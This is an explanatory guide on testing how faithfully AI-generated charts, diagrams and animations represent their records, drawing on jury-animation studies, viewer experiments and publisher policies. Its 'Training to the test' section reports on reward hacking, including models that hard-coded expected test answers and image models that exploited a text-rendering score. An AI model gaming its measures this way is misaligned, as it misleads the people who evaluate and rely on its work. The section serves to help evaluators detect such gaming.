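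A chart's effect also depends on the topic and on what the chart is compared with. *Attitudinal Effects of Data Visualizations and Illustrations in Data Stories* (2024) compared charts with illustrations instead of text, using versions of a long article about the water crisis. The version with only data charts had a stronger emotional effect on readers than the one with only illustrations, and it significantly changed their initial attitudes. The experiment covered a single topic, and a chart that has more effect than an illustration might still have no more effect than a clear sentence.

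### Animations in mock trials

In experiments published in 1997, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn asked mock jurors to decide whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, the body lay either 5–10 feet or 20–25 feet from the building, and a computer animation either supported or contradicted this evidence.

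The distance matters because it depends on how fast the man was moving when he left the roof. If the roof was 20 m high, the fall would take about two seconds, so landing 5–10 feet away would require a horizontal speed of 0.8 to 1.5 m/s, which is walking speed at most. Landing 20–25 feet away would require 3.0 to 3.8 m/s, which suggests a running jump. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, writes that the experiments showed how poorly people understand falling objects.

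When the animation was consistent with the physical evidence, it helped jurors reach a verdict that fitted that evidence, but an animation of one side's theory could lead them to a verdict that the evidence contradicted.

Animation may also affect memory and confidence. Norris describes an experiment by Linda Morell in which people remembered expert testimony better two weeks later if it had come with an animation rather than still pictures. This helps if the animation is accurate, but people might remember a false version of events just as well. According to the University of Illinois, Neal Roese and colleagues found that an animated re-creation raised people's confidence without necessarily making them more accurate. It also strengthened hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been easy to predict. In a trial over a road accident, this could make a driver seem careless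 for not foreseeing a crash that few people would have foreseen.

Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999), in *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, found no such effect in a more realistic setting. They filmed a four-hour mock trial based on a real case, in which a food company's truck hit a teenager's car as she turned onto a main road. In one version, her expert witness showed seven computer simulations of the crash, including some in which the truck drove more slowly and missed her. In the other, he presented the same conclusions using an aerial photograph and charts. The 525 students each watched one version and deliberated in 83 juries.

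| Average verdict | With simulations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Truck company's share of the blame | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Teenager's share of the blame | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Damages awarded to the teenager | $1.63 million | $1.69 million |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the company's share of the blame fell, although the simulations were meant to raise it. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval for this effect from about 12 percentage points less blame to 4 points more. The simulations could have helped the teenager slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

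This result also shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely on asking people what influenced them. Among jurors who saw the simulations, 38% agreed that they had blamed the company more because of them, although the verdicts show no sign of it. After interviewing jurors, the lawyer in the real case was convinced that the simulations had been decisive.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that their simulations may not have been good enough to influence anyone, and they looked cruder than a video an AI model could generate today. The setting may matter as much as the technology. Their jurors heard an opposing expert and hours of other testimony, and argued with one another. Many experiments instead ask one person to judge a short case in which the animation is a large part of the evidence. Norris warns that such tests are too simple, because real jurors hear challenges to the evidence and are accountable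 for their decisions. But a short experiment may be closer to how people usually watch clips online, alone and without hearing anyone cross-examine the maker.

### Realistic pictures and AI labels

An image model can add a realistic picture to any claim within seconds, and a picture can increase belief even if it contains no evidence. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments by Newman and colleagues, who showed people statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". People judged statements true more often when they came with a photograph of the subject, even though the photograph didn't help them decide whether the statement was true. Other researchers have replicated this result several times, but a large replication of a similar finding, that pictures of brains make scientific arguments more convincing,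 found little or no effect.

An AI-made photograph of macadamia nuts would be just as irrelevant to the claim as a real one, so labelling it "AI-generated" might not remove its influence. Viewers would learn where the picture came from, but could still find the claim easier to imagine.

Research on targeted advertising gives another reason to test whether labels work. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that advertisements matched to the people who see them kept an advantage even when people received a warning. The advertisements contained only text, so the result can't show how much a label reduces the influence of an AI-made image or video.

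Labels also differ in what they reveal. The disclaimer in the *Horcasitas* video disclosed the use of AI but not that the victim's sister had written the speech. A test should therefore compare a general label with a specific one, such as "His sister wrote these words".

### The three-group test

An evaluator can test whether a visual informs or persuades by randomly assigning viewers to see a faithful version, a subtly altered copy, or plain text with the same facts as the faithful version. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in knowledge and opinions, so later differences between them should come from what they saw.

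Suppose a town tries heat pumps and finds that they cut the average heating bill from £1,200 to £1,080 a year, a saving of 10%. The faithful visual is a bar chart of these two numbers. The altered copy has the same colours, size and title but shows the second bill as £840, a saving of 30%. The third group reads, "Heat pumps cut the average heating bill from £1,200 to £1,080 a year."

The altered copy should change only one material claim. If it also looked more professional, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the number or the design had influenced people. The text shouldn't add or omit any evidence, and it should give numbers as digits, because spelling them out may have made the text harder to use in Dragicevic and Jansen's first experiment.

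Each viewer sees one version and answers three kinds of question:

- **Attitude:** "The council should help households pay for heat pumps", rated from 0 to 100 both before and after viewing.
- **Belief:** "By what percentage did the average bill fall?", with a box for typing a number.
- **Confidence:** "How sure are you of that number?", from 0 to 100.

The order of the questions can affect the answers. If the evaluator asks about the saving first, viewers may work it out and then use it when rating the policy. Dragicevic and Jansen avoided this by asking whether people believed in the drug before testing their understanding. But they acknowledge that, with this order, some people may not have thought about the numbers until they reached the second question.

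If the chart stays on the screen, the belief question mainly tests how well viewers can read it. Hiding the chart first shows what they remember, which is closer to what they would tell a friend or use in a decision. The evaluator should make the same choice for all three groups.

The test should also include a few claims that the altered chart leaves unchanged, such as the bill without a heat pump. If viewers of the altered chart get those wrong too, they may have paid less attention. Asking about something the record doesn't cover, such as whether the homes became warmer, can reveal conclusions that viewers drew for themselves. That question needs "the information didn't say" as an option.

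### Calculating belief error

For a question with a numerical answer, the evaluator can calculate belief error as follows:

Belief error = |viewer's answer − value in the record|

If the true saving was 10%, someone who thinks it was 25% has a belief error of 15 percentage points. The evaluator should calculate the size of each person's error before averaging. If half the viewers answer 0% and half answer 20%, the average answer is correct even though every viewer is wrong by 10 points.

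This happened to some extent in Dragicevic and Jansen's first experiment. People who saw the chart typically gave answers closer to 11 patients out of 20 than people who didn't. But overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so the average answers were nearly the same, at 9.1 with the chart and 9.2 without it.

The direction of the errors is still worth reporting. A chart altered to show a larger saving should push viewers' answers upwards. If they err equally in both directions, the chart probably confused them.

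Simple distance works poorly for very small or very large probabilities. Believing that a risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 10 is a dangerous mistake, but the two differ by only about 10 percentage points, as do 40% and 50%. Dragicevic and Jansen therefore converted each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and measured the distance between the log-odds values. On that scale, 40% and 50% are 0.4 apart, while 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 are 7.0 apart.

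A false belief might do more harm when viewers are confident in it. People who are certain that the saving was about 30% are probably less likely to check the figure before buying a heat pump than people who are unsure. The evaluator can report the share of viewers who give an answer outside the claim list's tolerance and rate their confidence at 80 or more.

### What different results would mean

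All the results in this table are invented. Belief error is in percentage points, and the last column is the average change in support for the council's policy on the 100-point scale.

| Group | Average estimate of the saving | Belief error | Confidence | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful chart | 11% | 3.0 | 70 | +8 |
| Altered chart | 28% | 18.0 | 71 | +8 |
| Plain text | 11% | 3.5 | 62 | +3 |

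As intended, viewers of the altered chart believed the saving was much larger than viewers of the faithful chart did. Yet support for the policy rose by 8 points in both groups, so the size of the saving can't explain the change. The text group believed in the same saving as the faithful chart's group, but its support rose by only 3 points. The extra 5 points seem to come from using a chart, regardless of which saving it showed.

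Suppose instead that support had risen by 8 points with the faithful chart and 20 with the altered one. People would then have been responding to how large they believed the saving was. The altered chart would still be harmful, but it would have worked by misinforming them, and correcting the number might undo much of the effect.

If support had risen by 3 points in all three groups, neither chart would have been more persuasive than text. The altered chart would still fail a test of faithfulness, because its viewers' beliefs were off by 18 points.

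Support could change equally even if viewers are paying attention to the facts. Some people might favour the policy if heat pumps save any money at all, so a 10% saving would persuade them as much as a 30% saving. The evaluator can check this with another altered chart in which the average bill rises to £1,320. If support still goes up by 8 points, viewers are ignoring even the direction of the evidence. If support falls, they are taking the facts into account.

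Equal changes are also uninformative if nobody noticed the altered number, so the belief question checks for this. If the group with the altered chart had put the saving at 11%, its attitudes would not show how people respond to false information.

Dragicevic and Jansen suggest a further comparison. If a chart adds much more to persuasion than to understanding, as measured by standardised differences, some of the persuasion probably came from something other than the facts. Suppose that belief errors in the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 5 and changes in support have one of 20. Comparing the faithful chart with text gives:

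Understanding = (3.5 − 3.0) ÷ 5 = 0.10

Persuasion = (8 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.25

The chart persuaded people more than it helped them understand. But this result depends on a good test of understanding. If the only question is so easy that nearly everyone answers it correctly from the text, the chart can't raise scores much, and its effect on understanding will look too small. Dragicevic and Jansen recommend using several comprehension questions for this reason.

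### How many viewers are needed

Effects of this kind are usually small, so an experiment needs many people. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding an effect of a given size if it exists. With the conventional 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here, d is the standardised difference the evaluator wants to detect. For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives about 393 people per group, or 1,179 for all three. If the evaluator expects to exclude 10% of participants for failing attention checks, they should recruit about 1,310. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require four times as many people.

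Many published experiments were much smaller. Tal and Wansink had about 30 people per group, so a difference had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small experiments usually miss small effects, and those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate them. Heyer and colleagues compared charts with text using 80 people per group. If the true difference was the 0.31 standard deviations they estimated, they had only about a 50% chance of getting a significant result.

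Showing that two groups are equal takes a different calculation. A test that finds no significant difference between the faithful and altered charts may have had too few viewers. The evaluator should decide in advance how small a difference would count as equal, then check that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations (4 points of support in the example), the usual method uses a 90% confidence interval and needs about 430 people per group for 80% power, slightly more than the 393 needed to detect a difference of the same size.

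Charts may affect supporters and opponents differently, so the evaluator should use the first attitude question to separate the two and compare the effects. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on two equal halves of the sample takes nearly 1,600 people per group, about four times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size. With a smaller sample, the evaluator can still report the two halves separately but should present the comparison as tentative.

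Testing many viewers doesn't make up for testing few visuals. If 1,179 people see versions of the same heating chart, the result applies to that chart. To test an AI system, the evaluator should use visuals on many topics and show each person a few of them. The analysis has to account for differences between topics as well as between people.

Dragicevic and Jansen published their questions, data and analysis programs, along with working copies of all four experiments. Evaluators could replace the two-bar chart with an AI-made version and repeat the test with few other changes.

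### Adding labels or motion

To test an "AI-generated" label, the evaluator can show labelled copies of the faithful and altered charts to two more groups. A useful label would reduce the influence of the altered chart without making people distrust the faithful one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the label lowers the average estimate from 28% to 20% for the altered chart and from 11% to 5% for the faithful one. The label has made people more sceptical of both charts, and those who saw the faithful one are further from the truth than they would have been without it.

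Another group could see the altered chart with a specific correction, such as "The second bill should be £1,080". If the correction brings estimates back to 10% but support stays 8 points higher, it hasn't undone the altered chart's effect on attitudes.

For an animation, the text group can read a transcript that describes the same events in the same order. In the accident example, the faithful clip could show the car at the investigator's estimate of 73 km/h and the altered one at 85 km/h. Viewers would estimate the speed and decide how much the driver was to blame. Adding a group that sees only still pictures from the faithful clip would help separate the effect of motion from the effect of seeing any picture. To make the test more like a trial, the evaluator can let everyone hear a challenge to the animation before answering, since an effect that disappears after cross-examination matters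 less in court.

### Debriefing

A third of the participants in this experiment see something false, and the evaluator must not leave them believing it. An ethics committee should review the altered visuals before the experiment. Dragicevic and Jansen set a good example by using a fictional drug, because a false belief about a product that doesn't exist is unlikely to hurt anyone. False information about real medicines, emergencies or how to vote is much riskier.

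The evaluator can warn participants beforehand that some of the material may contain errors. This is more honest than implying that everything is accurate, but it may make people unusually suspicious, so the altered chart may have less effect than it would in everyday life. Giving all groups the same warning keeps the comparison fair.

When participants finish, the evaluator should show those who saw the altered chart the faithful one beside it, mark the wrong number and explain why they changed it. A general statement that "some information was false" isn't enough. The evaluator should then ask the belief question again. If many people still think the saving was 30%, the debriefing has failed and needs a clearer correction. People who leave early should get the same explanation on an exit page or by message.

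Debriefing also limits what the evaluator can learn about memory. Morell tested recall after two weeks, but it would be wrong to leave people misinformed for that long just to see whether a false belief lasts. The evaluator can instead correct everyone on the first day and contact them again two weeks later. If the people who saw the altered chart now give answers closer to 30% again, the correction did not last and they need to be corrected again.

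## Choosing measures and reaching a verdict

No single measure covers every step from the record to what the viewer believes, so an evaluator has to choose several and decide what to do when their results conflict.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program | the code | crashes, missing pictures | anything wrong in the picture |
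| Matching values | the chart's data and a correct table | wrong or missing numbers | swapped labels |
| Matching labels with values | the same, plus agreed names for the labels | wrong numbers and swapped labels | misleading design |
| Tracing values to their source | the record and the chart's data | misread and unsupported numbers | misleading design, entries left out |
| Rule-based chart checker | the code or exact axis data | cut, reversed or uneven axes | wrong data, false titles |
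| Lie factor | bar lengths and values | exaggerated bars | wrong values, selected dates |
| Text read-back | a list of required labels | garbled or missing words | correct words in the wrong place |
| Yes/no questions | a claim list and a tested judge model | errors the questions cover | everything else |
| Comparing boxes and arrows | a list of correct connections | missing, reversed and invented arrows | wrong numbers |
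| Measuring motion | object positions in each frame | wrong order, direction or speed | false narration |
| Image similarity | a reference picture or description | pictures of the wrong thing | small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Viewer test | hundreds of people | false beliefs | where the error began |

Running the program and comparing images are the easiest tests, but *ChartAnchor* (2025) notes that benchmarks relying on them don't check the data. *DiagramEval* (2025) describes a diagram that got a perfect image-text similarity score against its description, although it showed no clear flow from one step to the next. Comparing the paths through the diagram revealed the problem. For charts made from documents, *Doc2Chart* (2025) recommends tracing values to the source tables, partly because judge models often misread data in charts.

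Researchers often favour a measure whose scores agree with people's ratings. For *VegaChat* (2026), ten people rated how well each of 171 generated charts matched a reference chart, and four automated scores correlated with their ratings at between 0.46 and 0.73. A high correlation therefore shows that a score tracks resemblance to the reference chart, but the score could still miss a wrong number in that chart.

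Popularity is an even weaker guide. On LMArena, a site where people vote for the AI output they prefer, GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first and Seedream 4.5 fourth. *IGenBench*, which checks infographics against their requests, placed Seedream second and GPT-Image-1.5 third.

### One chart with two faults

Suppose an AI system charts the bakery's sales of 100, 102, 104 and 110 thousand pounds but swaps the labels of the last two quarters. It then puts the bars in date order and starts the axis at 98. The bars are 2, 4, 12 and 6 units high, so sales seem to halve in the last quarter, although they actually rose by 5.8%.

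| Measure | Swapped labels | Cut axis |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | missed | missed |
| Matching values | missed (F1 = 1) | missed |
| Matching labels with values | caught (F1 = 0.5) | missed |
| Tracing values to the ledger | caught | missed |
| Rule-based chart checker | missed | caught |
| Lie factor | missed | caught (9.2 for the last two bars) |
| Text read-back | missed | missed |
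| Yes/no questions | caught if one asks which quarter was highest | caught if one asks where the axis starts |
| Image similarity | may lower the score, without a reason | may lower the score, without a reason |
| Viewer test | caught if people name the best quarter | caught if people estimate the change |

The measures for arrows and motion don't apply to this chart. Matching labels with values and checking the axis in the code would find both faults within seconds. A viewer test could also find both, but it would take much longer. To learn how much harm each fault did, the evaluator would also need to test versions of the chart with only one fault each.

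### Why an average can hide a serious error

Suppose the evaluator gives the chart 1 for running, 1 for its values, 1 for its text, 0.5 for its labels and 0 for its axis. The average is 0.70, which is fairly high for a chart that shows a rise as a collapse. Adding five easy checks that the chart passes, such as whether it has a title and four bars, would raise the average to 0.85 even though the chart would be the same.

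The choice between averaging and requiring every answer to be right can also change which system scores higher. Seedream 4.5 passed more of the *IGenBench* questions than GPT-Image-1.5, but GPT-Image-1.5 made about twice as many infographics that passed every question. GPT-Image-1.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants infographics they can use without repairs.

A stricter rule is to fail a picture for any material error. A diagram that shows refrigerant flowing backwards misleads viewers even if it spells "compressor" correctly. Under this rule, adding easy items can't rescue a failing picture, because no number of correct items offsets a serious error.

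Examiners face the same choice. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* contrasts compensatory scoring, in which a good result in one part makes up for a bad one elsewhere, with conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in every part. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons performed eight simulated tasks. Nine passed on their total score, but only one passed all eight tasks. Nine also passed under a compromise that required the overall pass mark and a pass on at least half the tasks.

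### The problem with long visuals

The strict rule makes long visuals very hard to pass. If a picture makes 20 independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is:

0.97²⁰ = 0.54

The table shows how quickly that chance falls as a visual gets longer.

| Accuracy of each claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 16% |
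| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

A one-page diagram and a six-minute video made with equal care would therefore get very different pass rates. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same pictures, so completely correct pictures are more common than these numbers suggest, but longer visuals are still at a disadvantage.

A judge model's false alarms make this worse, because they also add up as the number of claims grows. The dental study notes that compensatory scoring tends to give more consistent results. A person should therefore confirm any error before a picture fails because of it.

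These are good reasons to limit the rule to material claims, but they don't justify publishing a video with a known material error. If one scene in the six-minute video is wrong, the maker can correct that scene and have it checked again. To compare AI systems, the evaluator should report both the number of material errors per 100 claims and the share of visuals with none. The error rate doesn't penalise longer visuals, and the pass rate shows how often a visual would need correcting.

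Evaluators can still average minor errors, as long as they report that average separately. If a judge model gives the scores, the average needs a pass mark based on human ratings, because *From Charts to Code* (2025) found that judge models ranked charts much as people did but scored them higher.

### What a clean test proves

An evaluator who checks 60 visuals and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding none in 60 visuals would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

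A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. With no errors in n visuals, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 visuals with no errors. One serious error among the 60 would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%.

Medical researchers use this rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, and thoroughness matters just as much when checking visuals. If the checker catches only 60% of serious errors and finds none in 60 visuals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8% (5% ÷ 0.6).

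*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 12 of the 60 visuals were animations, the clean result says little about animations. The shortcut is inaccurate for such small samples, but the full calculation allows an error rate of up to 22%:

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

All these limits hold only if the visuals are a random sample of the system's work and their errors are independent. Sixty versions of the same bakery chart provide much less evidence than 60 charts from different records.

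### Testing the hard cases

A random sample may contain few of the visuals most likely to go wrong. If 10% of a system's charts come from long documents, a sample of 60 will include only about six of them. The evaluator can instead sort the requests by difficulty and sample more of the hard ones, such as those involving dense text, several calculations, gaps in the evidence, or arrows that contradict common knowledge.

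The evaluator then has to correct for this choice when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose they check 20 easy charts and find 1 with a serious error (5%), then check 40 hard ones and find 10 (25%). The raw rate is 11 ÷ 60 = 18%, but if 90% of everyday requests are easy, the estimate for everyday use is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

Both group rates belong in the results, because someone who charts only company filings would face something closer to 25%.

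### Training to the test

A measure can stop working once developers train a system to score well on it, because the system may learn to raise its score without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that image models trained on a text-rendering score may produce gigantic lettering or ignore complex instructions. Similarly, if a judge model scores charts by answering yes/no questions and tends to rely on the printed text, a chart system trained on those scores might print "Sales rose in every quarter" above bars that show a fall.

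In an experiment on repairing computer programs, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) rewarded models only for passing tests they could see. The models came to pass nearly all of them, but their accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. They had increasingly stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of repairing the programs.

Training on a measure doesn't always have this effect. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to reproduce charts as code, for twice the usual number of steps. The training score and a separate score from GPT-4o rose together, although visual quality slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 towards the end. GPT-4o was a sensible check because the task was to copy charts, so the original chart was the record. For a chart made from a long report, a judge that sees only pictures would miss hidden data errors.

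*CharTide* (2026) tested whether its model's reward had risen only because more of the model's programs ran successfully. The average reward per working chart rose too, which rules out that explanation. But this check used the same reward, so it couldn't show whether the model had learned to exploit it.

An evaluator should keep some records and claim lists secret and include at least one measure that the developers didn't use in training. If the training score rises while the hidden score stays flat, the system has probably learned to raise its score without making its pictures more faithful. A person may be able to see how by inspecting some of the highest-scoring pictures.

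### What publishers require

Elsevier, a large academic publisher, updated its rules in August 2026. Its policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, treats different kinds of figure differently:

- **Explanatory images:** Authors may use AI for flow charts, timelines and schematic illustrations. The caption must name the tool and version and explain how the authors used it.
- **Charts of data:** Authors may use AI only if the chart comes directly from the underlying data, by reproducible methods that the paper describes. Editors may ask for documentation.
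- **Primary research images:** Authors may not use AI to create or alter images such as microscope pictures and X-rays, even to adjust the brightness. AI-assisted imaging that is part of the research method is allowed if the paper describes it.
- **Graphical abstracts:** Authors may not use general-purpose AI image tools for these visual summaries of a paper.

Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that the rules for drawings of ideas differ from those for pictures of evidence because the two play different roles in a paper. The rule on charts comes closest to a test of faithfulness, and it seems to exclude charts generated directly as pixels, which have no reproducible path from the data. Elsevier's rules for books are stricter and generally don't allow AI-made figures, according to *Elsevier Style, Permission Guides, and Book Policies for Authors, Editors,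 and Contributors*.

Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* generally bans generative AI images, including scientific diagrams and animations, but not flow charts and simple graphs. An Elsevier journal could therefore publish an illustrated heat pump diagram with a disclosure, but a Springer Nature journal normally couldn't. Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* describes an exception for tools built on specific scientific data that people can attribute and check.

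RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that the medical journal JAMA prohibits AI-made or AI-altered clinical images, illustrations and video unless they are part of a disclosed research method. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) says that authors remain responsible for accuracy.

News organisations rely more on editing and labels. In 2023 the AP news agency told its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", and MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that a journalist must still review all AI output. The BBC labels AI output that people could mistake for real, according to an interview published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025). A bar chart with a wrong number is unlikely to need a label under that test, because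 nobody would mistake it for a recording.

These policies assign responsibility and require disclosure, but they offer little guidance on checking accuracy. A chart can meet every disclosure rule and still have two labels swapped. Elsevier requires authors to verify that their images are accurate, but it doesn't specify how many values to trace or what size of error is acceptable.

### Three levels of checking

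The amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could correct it later.

| | Classroom diagram | Published chart | Court exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | a teacher who knows the subject | someone who didn't make the chart | an expert for each side |
| What they check | every material claim | every material value, a sample of the rest, the code and the design | every element, its source and its range of error |
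| What fails it | a material error | a material error or a material value with no source | a material error or a material element that no witness supports |
| What comes with it | the source, the AI tool and any important simplifications | the data, code, claim list, AI tool and version, and any invented elements | all of these, plus the original files, the requests to the AI system and alternative versions |

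A teacher can check ten claims about a heat pump against the manual in a few minutes and correct a missed error in the next lesson. But the level of checking needed depends on the consequences of an error, so a diagram that teaches nurses to calculate doses needs at least as much checking as a published chart.

Readers of a published chart usually can't question its maker, so they need the data and code. If the data are confidential, as with patient records, the publisher can let an independent checker examine them and publish the claim list with the checker's results. For a visual made by an image model, the maker can supply the prompt and the model's version instead of code, but the picture itself still needs checking because the same prompt may produce a different image next time.

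In court, the other side needs the files early enough to test them. The list of invented elements should be specific. For the road accident, it might include the colour of both cars, the drivers' faces and the blue car's driver turning to look. The colours and faces could stay in the animation if clearly labelled, but the turn of the head suggests that the driver was distracted, so it should be removed unless a witness supports it.

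At any level, the verdict should name the record used, the number of claims checked and the errors found. For a corrected bakery chart, it could read, "We checked the chart against the ledger dated 3 February. All 9 material claims are correct to within £500. We found one minor error, which is that the legend uses the wrong shade of blue. We found no invented elements."
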